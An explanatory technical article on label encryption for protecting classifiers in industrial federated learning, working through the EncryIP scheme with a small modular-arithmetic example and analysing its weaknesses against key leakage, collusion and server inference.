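# Label encryption as a defence for models and labels in industrial federated learning

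## Federated learning and what can be stolen from it

Federated learning lets several data holders train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. They exchange model parameters or intermediate results instead of records. Label encryption is a proposed addition in which the participants train on coded class labels. The finished model's outputs then mean nothing without a secret key, and nobody has to show the true labels to the others. The name comes from a 2025 paper by Yuan and Nie. How much such a code can protect depends on what an attacker already has, and ordinary federated training reveals a lot.

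### One round of training

In a hypothetical example, three factories run the same type of milling machine. Each records vibration and motor current, and its technicians label every recording with one of five machine states: normal running, tool wear, imbalance, bearing damage or overheating. The first factory has 6,000 labelled recordings, the second 3,000 and the third 1,000. None has many recordings of bearing damage, so the three agree to train a single classifier together.

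The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed at Google for mobile phones. A central server coordinates the work, and the participants, called clients, do the training. One round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current model to the clients. The model is a long list of numbers, its weights. With thousands of phones the server picks a random fraction of them each time; with three factories it can use them all.
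2. Each client trains the model on its own data. It splits the data into small batches, and for each batch b it moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error: w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b), where ℓ is the error on the batch and η the size of the step. With batches of 50 and five passes over its data, the first factory takes 600 such steps before it sends anything.
3. Each client returns its new weights to the server.
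4. The server averages them, counting each client in proportion to its data: w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + (n₃/n)·w₃, where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of recordings and n is their sum. If one particular weight comes back as 0.20, 0.40 and 0.10, its new shared value is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.25.

The server then sends out the averaged model and the next round begins.

Federated averaging relies on every round starting from a common copy of the model. McMahan and colleagues showed why this matters by averaging pairs of digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging trains locally for long stretches to reduce communication,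 and needs 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than a method that synchronises after every step.

### Same features or same machines

The three factories are an example of horizontal federated learning, in which the clients measure the same things on different machines. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different measurements of the same machines. For example, the company that built the milling machines might keep the logs of their motor controllers, while a factory has the vibration data and the technicians' labels. In *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2024) call the party with the labels the active party and a party with only features a passive party.

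To train the model, the two parties first match their records so that both are working on the same recording. The passive party runs its logs through its own part of the network and sends the result to the active party. The active party combines that result with its own data to make a prediction, compares the prediction with the true label, and sends back a gradient, a set of numbers the passive party uses to adjust its part. Each party updates its own weights, and they go on to the next batch.

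Horizontal and vertical federated learning differ in two ways that matter for theft. In the horizontal setting, every client ends up with a complete model that it can run alone, while in the vertical setting each party has only a piece and the parties must cooperate on every prediction. A horizontal client also sends weights that blend thousands of recordings, while a vertical partner receives numbers tied to individual recordings that it can identify. Yu and colleagues judge the vertical setting more exposed for this reason. A passive party can even try to infer the hidden labels from the gradients it receives.

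### Why industrial firms use it

Some of the reasons are legal. *FedTR* (2026), a framework for visual inspection on production lines, considers plants whose data fall under Singapore's and Europe's privacy laws. Privacy law is probably not the main obstacle in factories, though, because most of their data describe machines. Siemens and Katulu's *Federated Learning in Industry* (2023) cites export controls on production data for goods with military uses, and timestamps that would let an outsider estimate a publicly traded company's output. It also cites trade secrets, the cost of moving large volumes of sensor data, and the risk that a central data pool would attract hackers. Another reason is that some faults are rare. *Federated Learning in Chemical Engineering* (Dutta, Leal de Freitas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of defective pills, which are too rare in any one plant to train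 a good detector, and whose images could reveal how the plant makes its pills.

The Siemens paper documents a working installation. Two Siemens factories, in Erlangen and Amberg, make circuit boards, and their inspection cameras missed faults and rejected good boards. An earlier model corrected some of these errors but handled only the board types it had seen in training. Siemens and Katulu, a Hamburg company that sells a federated learning platform, trained a neural network across both sites. In operation, its recall, the share of relevant cases it finds, rose from 77% to 95%. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of its positive calls that are correct, rose from 84% to 98%.

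These figures come from the vendor and its customer, and they compare the federated model with its own early performance. Both plants belong to one company, which gave Katulu their initial data sets to build the first model. The case is therefore good evidence that federated learning can run on a factory floor, though only weak evidence of how it would work between firms that distrust each other. Siemens' *General, yet specific* (2026) reports that a single shared model forces compromises between two plants with different production lines and temperatures. Siemens has patented a variant that keeps some parameters local, and was still testing it in the laboratory as of June 2026.

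*Improving THT-AOI Image Classification through Federated Learning* (Rachinger, Thielen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the case of separate firms because it uses solder-joint images from several electronics manufacturers. Federated training cut the inspection system's false alarms by 23.6% on average while letting through 1% of real defects, a 12.1% relative improvement over models trained at single sites. *Federated Learning for Distributed CNC Tool Wear Prediction* (Khan, Stallmann and colleagues, 2026) divided real measurements among simulated clients. Its federated training was nearly as accurate as training on pooled data and much more accurate than training on each client's data alone. These results suggest that firms benefit from training a joint model, which also makes that model worth stealing.

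### What the classifier puts out

A neural network trains on numbers, so class names such as "tool wear" must be converted. Each name usually becomes a one-hot label, which is a list with one place per class, containing a 1 in the place of the true class and 0 everywhere else. With the five states in the order given above, tool wear becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and overheating becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1).

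The network works through a recording in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer takes the features that the earlier layers have extracted and computes five scores, z₁ to z₅, one per state. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄) + exp(z₅))

Scores of (1, 4, 0, 2, 0), for instance, give probabilities of about 0.04, 0.82, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.01. The second probability is the largest, so the factory reads the answer as tool wear. Training pushes the probability in the correct place towards 1.

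A small table outside the network, not the weights, records that the second output means tool wear. The network would have learned just as well with the five states in any other order. Label encryption relies on this separation between what a model computes and what its output means. However, almost all the training effort goes into the layers that extract features, and those layers are useful whatever the order of the outputs.

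### Two assets and five adversaries

The factories could lose both the working model and their private labels. A competitor that obtained the model could run it on its own machines without having collected any recordings. The labels are sensitive because they record how often things go wrong. For example, a data set that Bosch released from its production lines covers 1,184,687 parts, of which 6,879 failed quality control, so the labels alone reveal a failure rate of about 0.6%. Some federated methods reveal the labels directly. *Label synchronization for Hybrid Federated Learning in manufacturing and predictive maintenance* (Llasag Rosero, Silva and colleagues, 2024) simulates a federation on the Bosch data with an algorithm in which every party begins by sending its labels to the server.

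The simplest threat is an outsider who has stolen the model's weights, perhaps by copying them from a computer on the shop floor. This gives the outsider white-box access, which means they can run the model without limit, inspect every layer and retrain it.

An outsider who can only query the model has less information. This attacker sends it inputs, collects the answers and trains a substitute on them, which is called model extraction. Yu and colleagues note that an exact copy is hard to get this way, so practical attacks aim for similar accuracy or similar decision boundaries. Similar accuracy would be enough for a competitor that only wants to know when to change a tool.

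The server may also be an adversary. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the weights it receives. McMahan and colleagues accepted from the start that clients must place some trust in the server. They pointed out that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and usually contains much less. Even so, the update from a simple model that counts words reveals exactly which words a user typed. In the Siemens installation, each factory adds random noise to its weights before uploading them, which makes the training data harder to reconstruct but does not stop a factory from copying the finished model.

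This allows a client to resell the model. *EmbTracker* (2026), on federated language models, assumes that clients train exactly as agreed and then distribute the model for profit. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) assumes that any client might leak the model. Such clients are a problem for any defence that depends on a key, because a client entitled to use the model normally has the key too and can sell both.

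Parties can collude by combining what they hold. *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which each client's copy carries its own hidden mark. In a test with 20 data owners and an image classifier, averaging two clients' copies kept accuracy high and removed most of the marks' effect. The attack needs no training data and little computing, and one firm could carry it out alone by joining under two names. In a scheme that relies on encryption, the main risk is collusion between a client that knows the key and a server that sees everyone's messages.

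None of the five adversaries interferes with training. Participants could also send false updates to sabotage the model or extract more information, but a firm that hopes to use or sell the trained model has good reason not to damage it.

### What encryption can promise

In public-key encryption, the owner generates a public key and a secret key. Anyone may have the public key, which turns a message into an unreadable ciphertext, but only the secret key can turn the ciphertext back into the message. With only the public key, a factory could encrypt its own labels without being able to read those of the other factories.

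If encrypting "tool wear" always gave the same ciphertext, an attacker could encrypt all five possible states with the public key and compare the results with the ciphertexts in the data. *Why IND-CPA implies randomized encryption* explains that this attack always works. Keeping the public key secret would stop the attacker from encrypting the states, but identical labels would still look identical. If nine in ten ciphertexts were the same, they would almost certainly stand for normal running. Secure encryption therefore mixes fresh random numbers into every ciphertext so that encrypting the same message twice gives two different results, as the textbook chapter *Security against Chosen Plaintext Attacks* requires.

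The usual standard is IND-CPA security (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack), which is defined by a game. The attacker gets the public key and picks two messages. A referee encrypts one of them, chosen at random, and the attacker has to say which. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can be right noticeably more than half the time. This guarantee is strong, but it applies to ciphertexts made with fresh randomness. It does not automatically extend to a neural network trained on encrypted labels, which has to find some regularity in its targets to learn anything.

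Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data. A server could add up the factories' weights without reading them, and only the holder of the secret key could decrypt the sum. Schemes that support a limited set of operations are much faster than those that support any computation, and are more common in practical systems.

The factories can respond to their adversaries in four ways. They can encrypt the labels, as *EncryIP* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does for licensed models, so that a stolen copy gives answers the thief can't read. They can disguise the labels, for example by changing some at random, so that a partner can't be sure of any single label. They can encrypt the model, or the messages the server builds it from. Finally, they can mark the model, which doesn't stop a thief from using it but may show which client leaked it.

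## How label encryption locks a model

In EncryIP, a licensing scheme described by Mu and colleagues, a company trains a classifier and licenses it to several customers, who each receive the full set of weights. A customer can then pass the weights to somebody who never paid. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* describes such a leak from January 2024, when a user named "Miqu Dev" posted a language model on the sharing site Hugging Face. The model came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 on one benchmark. The head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of the company's older models. The copy carried a watermark, but people could still download and run it.

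An owner could give each customer a slightly different version of the model, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its source. Most existing methods require a separate training run for each version, which Mu and colleagues consider impractical. Training a large model can take months, and confidentiality agreements may limit how often the owner can use the data. The problem would be worse in a federation, because all the clients would have to take part in another full training run for each extra version. Some methods need only one run, because they teach the model special responses to a few hidden test inputs. Mu and colleagues object that anyone can still read such a model's ordinary answers, so a stolen copy remains fully usable.

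EncryIP trains one network on encrypted labels and gives every customer the same weights and a personal secret key. This requires an unusual kind of public-key encryption, in which many secret keys fit one public key. All the keys must decrypt any properly made ciphertext to the same result, so that one model can serve every customer. Each key must also decrypt certain malformed ciphertexts differently, so that the owner can find out whose key somebody is using. Long before anyone applied this kind of encryption to neural networks, Boneh and Franklin designed a version in *An Efficient Public Key Traitor Tracing Scheme* for broadcasters, whose subscribers can copy the keys out of their decoder boxes.

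### Keys, ciphertexts and fakes

The encryption works in a group, here a set of q numbers, where q is prime, with a form of multiplication that always gives a number in the set. Every number in the set is a power of one of them, the generator g₁. The powers repeat after q steps, so exponents are calculated modulo q, which means that only their remainder after division by q matters.

Mu and colleagues use a simplified form of a scheme that Cramer and Shoup (1998), in *A Practical Public Key Cryptosystem Provably Secure against Adaptive Chosen Ciphertext Attack*, introduced. It consists of four algorithms:

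- Gen generates the keys. The owner picks a secret number t and computes g₂ = g₁^t, then picks a pair (a₁, b₁) and computes h = g₁^a₁ · g₂^b₁. The public key is (g₁, g₂, h), and (a₁, b₁) is one secret key. For each further customer j, the owner picks an unused number bⱼ and computes aⱼ = a₁ + (b₁ − bⱼ)t.
- Enc encrypts a message m, which must itself be a member of the group. It draws a random number r and outputs three parts: u₁ = g₁^r, u₂ = g₂^r and u₃ = h^r · m.
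- Dec uses a secret key (a, b) to recover m = u₃ / (u₁^a · u₂^b).
- Fake produces a malformed ciphertext. It uses two different exponents, so that u₁ = g₁^r₁ and u₂ = g₂^r₂, and picks u₃ at random.

Enc hides the message behind the mask h^r. A customer with a key can compute that mask without knowing r, because u₁^a · u₂^b = (g₁^a · g₂^b)^r = h^r. Every customer's key works because g₁^a · g₂^b equals g₁^(a + tb), and the formula for aⱼ keeps a + tb the same for all customers.

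When a ciphertext is malformed, customers calculate the mask as h^r₁ · g₂^((r₂ − r₁)b). The last factor depends on b, which differs between customers, so each key yields a different mask and therefore a different message.

The scheme's secrecy depends on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption. In the form that Cramer and Shoup use, the assumption is that nobody can efficiently distinguish the pair (g₁^r, g₂^r) from two unrelated members of the group. This pair forms the first two parts of a proper ciphertext, so the assumption implies that somebody without the secrets cannot efficiently tell those parts from the ones in a fake.

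Mu and colleagues prove that under this assumption the scheme meets the IND-CPA standard. Suppose an attacker could tell, noticeably more than half the time, which of two messages a ciphertext contains. To check whether a given pair (u₁, u₂) is proper, a tester could choose a secret key (a, b), publish the matching public key, and encrypt one of the attacker's two messages as u₃ = u₁^a · u₂^b · m. If the pair is proper, this is a normal ciphertext and the attacker does better than chance. If it isn't, the mask u₁^a · u₂^b depends on which secret key the tester chose. Katz, Staub and colleagues (2004) show in *Lecture 9* that exactly q secret keys fit any one public key and that, to the attacker, all are equally likely. Each would give a different mask, so the attacker can only guess. The tester could therefore tell proper pairs from malformed ones by how often the attacker is right, which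 the assumption rules out. The proof relies on the same difference between keys that EncryIP uses to trace leaks.

EncryIP differs from the 1998 scheme in two ways. In Cramer and Shoup's scheme, users remove the mask with a single exponent, and the pair of exponents appears only in the security proof. Their ciphertexts also have a fourth part, which lets the recipient detect and reject malformed ciphertexts. This check protects against an attacker who can get ciphertexts of their choosing decrypted. Mu and colleagues had to leave it out because it would reject the malformed ciphertexts that tracing needs. The omission probably matters little in licensing, where an attacker with access to a device that holds a key could use that device to decrypt the model's outputs anyway.

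The name "CS-lite", which Mu and colleagues use for their version, can also be misleading. Katz and colleagues use "Cramer-Shoup lite" for a stronger scheme that keeps a simple check, and they present the version without that check as a modification of the older El-Gamal encryption.

### A worked example with five states

The numbers 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 form a group of order 5 under multiplication modulo 11. For example, 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 9. These are the nonzero remainders that square numbers leave when divided by 11. Katz and colleagues recommend groups of this kind, built on a prime p = 2q + 1. They advise against using all the numbers from 1 to p − 1 because an eavesdropper could then test which ones are squares, and this is enough to defeat the Diffie-Hellman assumption.

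Suppose the owner of the milling-machine classifier licenses it to two workshops, A and B. Five messages represent the five machine states: 1 for normal running, 3 for tool wear, 4 for imbalance, 5 for bearing damage and 9 for overheating.

The owner takes g₁ = 3, whose successive powers modulo 11 are 3, 9, 5, 4 and 1. With t = 2, g₂ is 3² = 9. Workshop A gets the key (1, 1), so h = 3 × 9 = 27, which is 5 modulo 11. For workshop B, the owner picks b = 3 and computes a = 1 + (1 − 3) × 2 = −3, which is 2 modulo 5. The key (2, 3) fits the same public key, because 3² × 9³ is also 5 modulo 11.

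To encrypt "imbalance", message 4, with r = 2, the owner computes:

- u₁ = 3² = 9
- u₂ = 9² = 81, which is 4 modulo 11
- u₃ = 5² × 4 = 100, which is 1 modulo 11

The ciphertext is (9, 4, 1). Workshop A multiplies 9 by 4 to get the mask, 36, which is 3 modulo 11. Dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11, so the message is 1 × 4 = 4. Workshop B computes the mask as 9² × 4³, which is also 3 modulo 11, so both workshops get the same message and read it as "imbalance".

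The ciphertext (3, 4, 1) is malformed because 3 is the first power of g₁ while 4 is the second power of g₂. Workshop A computes 3 × 4 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. It then divides 1 by 1 and gets message 1, normal running. Workshop B computes 3² × 4³, which is 4 modulo 11. It then divides 1 by 4 and gets message 3, tool wear.

This group is too small to keep t secret, because anyone can see that 9 is the square of 3. Boneh and Franklin suggest keys of about 160 bits, which would make q about 49 digits long.

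### From ciphertext to training target

Encryption requires exact values, but a neural network produces approximate ones. If the right number is 9, an output of 8.7 would ordinarily be a good prediction, but 8.7 is not in the group, and neither is the nearby number 8. Mu and colleagues address this with a "transfer function", which turns each of the three parts into a one-hot list of length q and joins the lists into a codeword of length 3q.

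With the group members in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 9, the ciphertext (9, 4, 1) becomes

(0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The network for the milling machines needs fifteen outputs instead of five. This limits the size of the group, because no network could have three outputs for every member of a group of cryptographic size. In their implementation, Mu and colleagues set q to the smallest prime that is at least the number of classes.

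Proper use of the scheme would call for a fresh random r for every recording. Mu and colleagues instead encrypt each class once and use the result for all its examples. The owner's codebook might then look like this:

| Machine state | Message | r | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 1 | 3 | (5, 3, 4) |
| Tool wear | 3 | 1 | (3, 9, 4) |
| Imbalance | 4 | 2 | (9, 4, 1) |
| Bearing damage | 5 | 4 | (4, 5, 1) |
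| Overheating | 9 | 1 | (3, 9, 1) |

Training would fail without this shortcut. If r changed with every recording, each part of the ciphertext, taken by itself, would be equally likely to be any of the five numbers, whatever the state of the machine, so a network trained to predict the parts would learn to give each number a probability of one fifth. Mu and colleagues justify the fixed codebook by pointing out that anyone with the public key can turn one ciphertext of a message into all the others, so a single ciphertext can represent the whole set.

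Because the owner reuses each ciphertext in the fixed codebook, the IND-CPA theorem no longer applies, and anyone who sees the training targets can identify the ciphertext for normal running by counting how often each one appears. This is harmless as long as the owner does all the training privately, as in the licensing case.

The training itself hardly changes. The owner replaces each label with its codeword and trains as usual, except for the loss function, the formula that measures the network's error. An ordinary classifier's target has a single 1, but a codeword has three. Mu and colleagues therefore use a soft-label loss, which accepts targets that spread their weight over several places. The usual form is

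ℓ = −(T₁ log p₁ + T₂ log p₂ + … + T₁₅ log p₁₅),

where T is the target and p the network's output. If one softmax function covers all fifteen outputs, the best possible answer for imbalance puts a probability of one third on each of the three correct places. The layers that extract features from the recordings stay as they were, which is why the method works with many types of network. Mu and colleagues tried three standard image classifiers and found little loss of accuracy.

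### From output to answer

A customer's copy of the model processes a new recording in several steps, which Mu and colleagues set out as a separate deployment algorithm:

1. The network computes its fifteen scores.
2. The software finds the positions of the three largest scores and converts them back into a ciphertext, for instance (9, 4, 1).
3. It draws a new random r and multiplies the three parts by g₁^r, g₂^r and h^r. With r = 1 the ciphertext becomes (5, 3, 5).
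4. It turns the new ciphertext into a codeword, which is the model's official output.
5. The customer converts the codeword back into a ciphertext and decrypts it with the secret key.

The ciphertext (5, 3, 5) still encrypts imbalance. The exponents add up, so it is the ciphertext Enc would have produced for message 4 with r = 3. The software needs only the public key to compute it. Over many recordings, imbalance appears as five different ciphertexts, and in a large group it would almost never appear as the same one twice.

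An incorrect key gives meaningless results. For example, the key (1, 2), which does not fit the public key, decrypts (9, 4, 1) to normal running and (5, 3, 5) to bearing damage, although both stand for imbalance. Over the five possible values of r, it returns each of the five states exactly once, so its results contain no information about the machine.

This randomisation restores some of the protection lost by using a fixed codebook, because someone who sees only the official outputs can't work out what each codeword means by counting. However, the software randomises the output after the network has produced its scores. A thief who has the weights can skip that step, read the scores directly and find (9, 4, 1) every time the network detects imbalance.

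Reading off the three largest scores also doesn't ensure that one falls in each block of five, as a valid ciphertext requires. Picking the largest score within each block would solve that problem, but the result could still mix parts of two codewords. If the scores favour tool wear, (3, 9, 4), and imbalance, (9, 4, 1), about equally, the network might take the first part from tool wear and the other two from imbalance. This gives (3, 4, 1), the malformed ciphertext from the worked example. Workshop A would read it as normal running and workshop B as tool wear, though they have the same model and the same recording. An ordinary classifier would have warned the operator by showing similar probabilities for the two states, whereas decryption returns a single state with no sign of doubt. How often this happens would depend on how consistently the network learns each codeword as a whole.

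### Tracing the customer who leaked

Mu and colleagues assume that a neutral arbitrator sells the model and holds a list of all the secret keys. If the arbitrator can see which key an unauthorised user has, it only needs to look that key up in the list. More often, the arbitrator will find only a service that answers queries without revealing its key.

The malformed ciphertexts are meant for this case. Before training, the arbitrator generates one with Fake, say (3, 4, 1), and pairs its codeword with an input unrelated to the task. Mu and colleagues use an arbitrary picture unlike those in the training data. For the milling machines, the input could be a recording of music. The arbitrator adds this pair to the training set so the network learns to output (3, 4, 1) for the music. It also records the result of decrypting that ciphertext with each customer's key.

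To investigate a suspicious service, the arbitrator submits the music and checks the diagnosis. "Normal running" means the service is using workshop A's key, and "tool wear" means it is using workshop B's. Randomising the outputs doesn't affect this test. With r = 1, the model would output (9, 3, 5) instead of (3, 4, 1), but the two keys would still return "normal running" and "tool wear" because the extra factor h^r cancels for every key that fits the public key.

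Mu and colleagues tested this with three types of network on four image collections. They ran each of the twelve combinations 30 times, changing the picture and choosing one customer as the source of the leak. The method identified the right customer every time in ten combinations. In the other two, both on a collection with 100 classes, it was right 97% of the time, which would correspond to one miss in 30.

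These tests assume that the unauthorised user decrypts in the normal way with a leaked key. Boneh and Franklin warn against relying on that assumption, because a pirate's decoder need not work like a legitimate one. They show that an earlier tracing scheme fails because colluding subscribers can construct something that decrypts correctly but is not any subscriber's key.

EncryIP's fixed codebook seems to allow an even simpler evasion. Workshop A could run the network on one known recording of each state, write down the five raw outputs, and pass on this table instead of its key. The recipient could read all the normal diagnoses. The music would produce (3, 4, 1), which isn't in the table. If the recipient's software chose the closest entry, it would report either imbalance or overheating, whose entries each differ from (3, 4, 1) in one part. Neither workshop A's key nor workshop B's would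 return either of these diagnoses, so the arbitrator's test would not identify the source. The tracing is therefore good evidence against a careless leaker but weaker evidence against one who understands the scheme.

### Adding a customer

Suppose workshop C wants a licence after training. The arbitrator picks an unused number, b = 4, and computes a = 1 + (1 − 4) × 2 = −5, which is 0 modulo 5. The new key is (0, 4). For the ciphertext (9, 4, 1), it gives a mask of 4⁴ = 256, or 3 modulo 11, which recovers the correct message, 4. Workshops A and B keep their keys, and nobody has to retrain the network.

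The hidden test also works for the newcomer. Workshop C's key decrypts (3, 4, 1) to imbalance, which differs from the result with either of the other keys, so the test can now identify three customers using the music the network has already learned. Mu and colleagues mention adding users this way as future work but did not test it.

There can be at most q customers, because each needs a different b. In the example, only (3, 0) and (4, 2) remain after workshop C joins. An owner who expects many customers would have to choose a larger group before training and accept a longer codeword.

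Cancelling a key is harder than issuing one, and EncryIP has no procedure for it. All customers have the same weights, and every key works with every copy. If workshop B's key became public, it would unlock a model stolen from workshop A.

*IDEA* (2024) avoids this by giving each user a separately encoded model that performs well only with that user's key, which the user embeds in the input images instead of applying to the output. A leaked key therefore compromises only one copy, but the owner has to produce and keep track of a different model for each user.

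*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) uses secret signing keys to address the same threat, an authorised user who leaks the model. A hash function, which scrambles data into a number that looks random, combines the user's key with the input to select a class. That class then swaps scores with the highest-scoring class. Each user's key thus produces its own pattern of labels on a shared set of test inputs, much as different EncryIP keys give different answers. Because the test set is shared, there is no need to store a separate one for each user.

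### Forged keys and altered weights

Mu and colleagues make two further security claims. One is that nobody can forge a key. They argue that a forged key would decrypt ciphertexts, so a successful forger could win the IND-CPA game, which the theorem rules out.

This is convincing for a large group and an attacker who holds no key. A customer who already has one key is in a better position than the theorem assumes, but still can't make another without t. Finding t means working out which power of g₁ gives g₂. This is the discrete logarithm problem, and it too is considered infeasible in a large group. In the five-member group, however, a random pair of numbers is a working key one time in five.

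Attackers can often erase a watermark by fine-tuning a model (training it a little further) or pruning it (deleting some of its weights). Mu and colleagues also argue that neither method can affect EncryIP, "regardless of the extent", because its protection lies in the data and not in a mark added to the weights.

This argument has some merit. The network has only learned to answer in codewords, so damage that destroyed them would also destroy the classifier. But the argument covers only an attacker who keeps using the codewords. The paper's experiment has the same limit, because it fine-tuned the network on encrypted labels. A thief with a few labelled recordings could instead train the network to give ordinary answers.

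### When customers collude

Mu and colleagues state that EncryIP assumes authorised users do not collude, and they leave collusion to future work. The scheme's security depends heavily on this assumption, because two customers who compare keys can recover the owner's secret t.

The sum a + tb is the same for every key, so workshops A and B can write 1 + t = 2 + 3t, which gives 2t = −1. Modulo 5, −1 is the same as 4, so t = 2. They can then use the owner's formula to make any key. If they make (0, 4) and distribute it with the model, the arbitrator's test will return "imbalance" and wrongly implicate workshop C.

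They could also avoid the test altogether by having their service decrypt each output with both keys and refuse to answer when the results differ. The keys give the same answer for every proper ciphertext but different answers for a malformed one, so the service would never respond to the music used in the test.

A larger group would not help against any of this, since the colluders need only a subtraction and a division. One firm with two licences could carry out the same attack alone.

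Boneh and Franklin built their system to withstand this attack. They show that colluders can only make new keys by combining the ones they hold, unless they can solve the discrete logarithm problem. They derive the keys from an error-correcting code, normally used to repair damaged messages, so a combined key can be broken down into the keys that went into it. As long as no more than k customers collude, the method identifies every customer whose key the pirates used and never accuses an innocent one.

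Protection against collusion makes ciphertexts longer. In this scheme they have 2k + 1 parts, where k is the maximum number of colluding customers it can withstand. EncryIP's three parts correspond to k = 1, a customer acting alone. Two colluders would require five parts, and twenty would require 41.

A label encryption scheme on this model would need q outputs for every part. For two colluders, Boneh and Franklin's rules require at least six keys and a q larger than six. The smallest suitable prime is 7, which gives 35 outputs, compared with 15 in the milling-machine network. That seems manageable for a small group of firms.

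Tracing would be more awkward. Boneh and Franklin's quick method starts from the pirate's key, which the investigator has to extract from the decoder. If the pirate hides several keys and switches between them, Boneh and Franklin instead test each possible group of suspects with malformed ciphertexts. A broadcaster can send a decoder any ciphertext at any time, but the owner of a locked classifier can only submit inputs, and so has to train the network in advance to give malformed responses. With six customers, the owner would need to prepare tests for only fifteen pairs before training, but would have no test for a customer who joined later.

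Mu and colleagues instead suggest replacing the encryption scheme with one based on a different mathematical assumption, decisional composite residuosity. They do not explain how that would stop two customers from combining their keys.

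## Label encryption inside federated training

Yuan and Nie (2025) published *Secure industrial federated learning: Label encryption for model protection* in *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (volume 160, article 111806). Searches found neither the article nor its abstract, so the protocols discussed below may not be theirs. Going by the subtitle, the aim is to protect the model rather than to keep the labels private. That fits Nie's other work, which is mostly on watermarking neural networks and includes three 2024 papers on proving who owns a federated model. Nie also took part in a Chinese national project on secure control systems for machine tools.

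EncryIP can't work in a federation without changes because it relies on one company doing all the training in private. In a federation, several firms hold the labels, and a server receives what each firm sends. Any federated version must specify who creates the codewords and who can read them, and it must remain secure even if the server analyses the updates.

### One codebook for all clients

In EncryIP, Mu and colleagues encrypt each class only once. If three factories each did this separately, every machine state would have three codewords.

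Suppose the milling-machine factories share the public key from the worked example, (3, 9, 5), but draw their own random numbers. To encrypt imbalance, which is message 4, the first factory draws r = 2 and gets (9, 4, 1), the second draws r = 1 and gets (3, 9, 9), and the third draws r = 3 and gets (5, 3, 5). Each factory then trains its copy of the network towards a different target, and the server averages the copies. If the factories' imbalance recordings look alike and are split 6:3:1, like the rest of their data, the best the shared network can do on the first part of the codeword is to give 9 a probability of 0.6, 3 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.1.

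All three ciphertexts decrypt to imbalance, so the network would still be right whenever it output any one of them in full. But its margin of confidence is much smaller than that of a network with a single target, and an unusual recording could change one part of the codeword without changing the others. For example, the mixture (9, 9, 9) combines the first part of the first factory's ciphertext with the other two parts of the second factory's. This mixture is malformed, so the key (1, 1) decrypts it to bearing damage and the key (2, 3) decrypts it to overheating.

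Separate public keys for each factory would be worse, because the same codeword could mean normal running at one factory and bearing damage at another, and the averaged output would have no consistent meaning.

The clients therefore need the same codebook. One factory could draw the random numbers and send the table to the others over an encrypted connection, or the factories could pay an outside firm to do it. *SAAFL*, by Akram, Pham and colleagues, uses such an outsider, a "trusted dealer" who hands out keys before training starts, although those keys encrypt updates rather than labels.

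A factory that encodes its own "imbalance" labels as (9, 4, 1) knows what that codeword means. The dealer could limit this knowledge by giving each factory only the codewords for the states in its own data. However, the factories in the example trained together because none of them had many recordings of bearing damage, and a factory that can't read the codeword for a fault can't use the model to detect it.

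### Where to keep the key

The simplest arrangement gives every client a key, or just the codebook, so that each can decode the model's diagnoses on its own machines without outside help. This only keeps outsiders from reading the diagnoses, since any client can leak the key or codebook, or sell it along with the model. Giving each client a different key, as in EncryIP, would help trace a client that passes on its key, but not one that passes on the codebook.

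A second possibility is a trusted labelling module, which could be a sealed device in each factory or a service run by a neutral firm. It would convert the label "imbalance" into (9, 4, 1) for training, and later convert the model's outputs back into diagnoses. Its operator could switch it off for a client whose contract had ended, which would solve EncryIP's problem with cancelling keys. However, the factories would have to trust the module with their labels, and a technician could copy the codebook by submitting one label of each kind and recording the outputs.

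Sealing the training software inside the module would block that route, but every factory would still have the complete model. A factory could run one of its own recordings of imbalance through the network and read the codeword from the raw scores. To prevent this, the module would also have to keep the weights inside. The sealed hardware would then be protecting the model, and the coded labels would add very little.

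The third option is to leave the key with the model's owner. The clients help train the network but send every output to the owner for decryption. This might suit a machine builder that trains a model across its customers' plants and sells them the diagnoses. It would work poorly for the three factories, because they would depend on someone else to decrypt the outputs of a model trained on their own data.

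Public-key encryption doesn't prevent clients from decrypting labels here, even if only the owner holds the private key. The owner has to give clients a shared codebook with one fixed ciphertext per class, and a client can use it to look up the class for any ciphertext. To keep the codebook private, the owner would have to label the recordings itself. The factories would then have to share their data with the owner, which federated learning is supposed to avoid.

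### What one update reveals

Unlike the clients, the server can do its job without the codebook, because it only averages weights, which doesn't require knowing what the outputs mean. But it also has access to the changes training made to the network's last layer, and these depend very directly on the labels.

Take an ordinary classifier first. If a recording's true class is c, the usual error is

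ℓ = −log p_c = −z_c + log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄) + exp(z₅)).

The gradient measures how ℓ changes when one score zᵢ changes. The logarithm of the sum contributes exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum, which is just pᵢ. The term −z_c contributes −1 if i is the true class and nothing otherwise. With y as the one-hot label, this gives

∂ℓ/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ.

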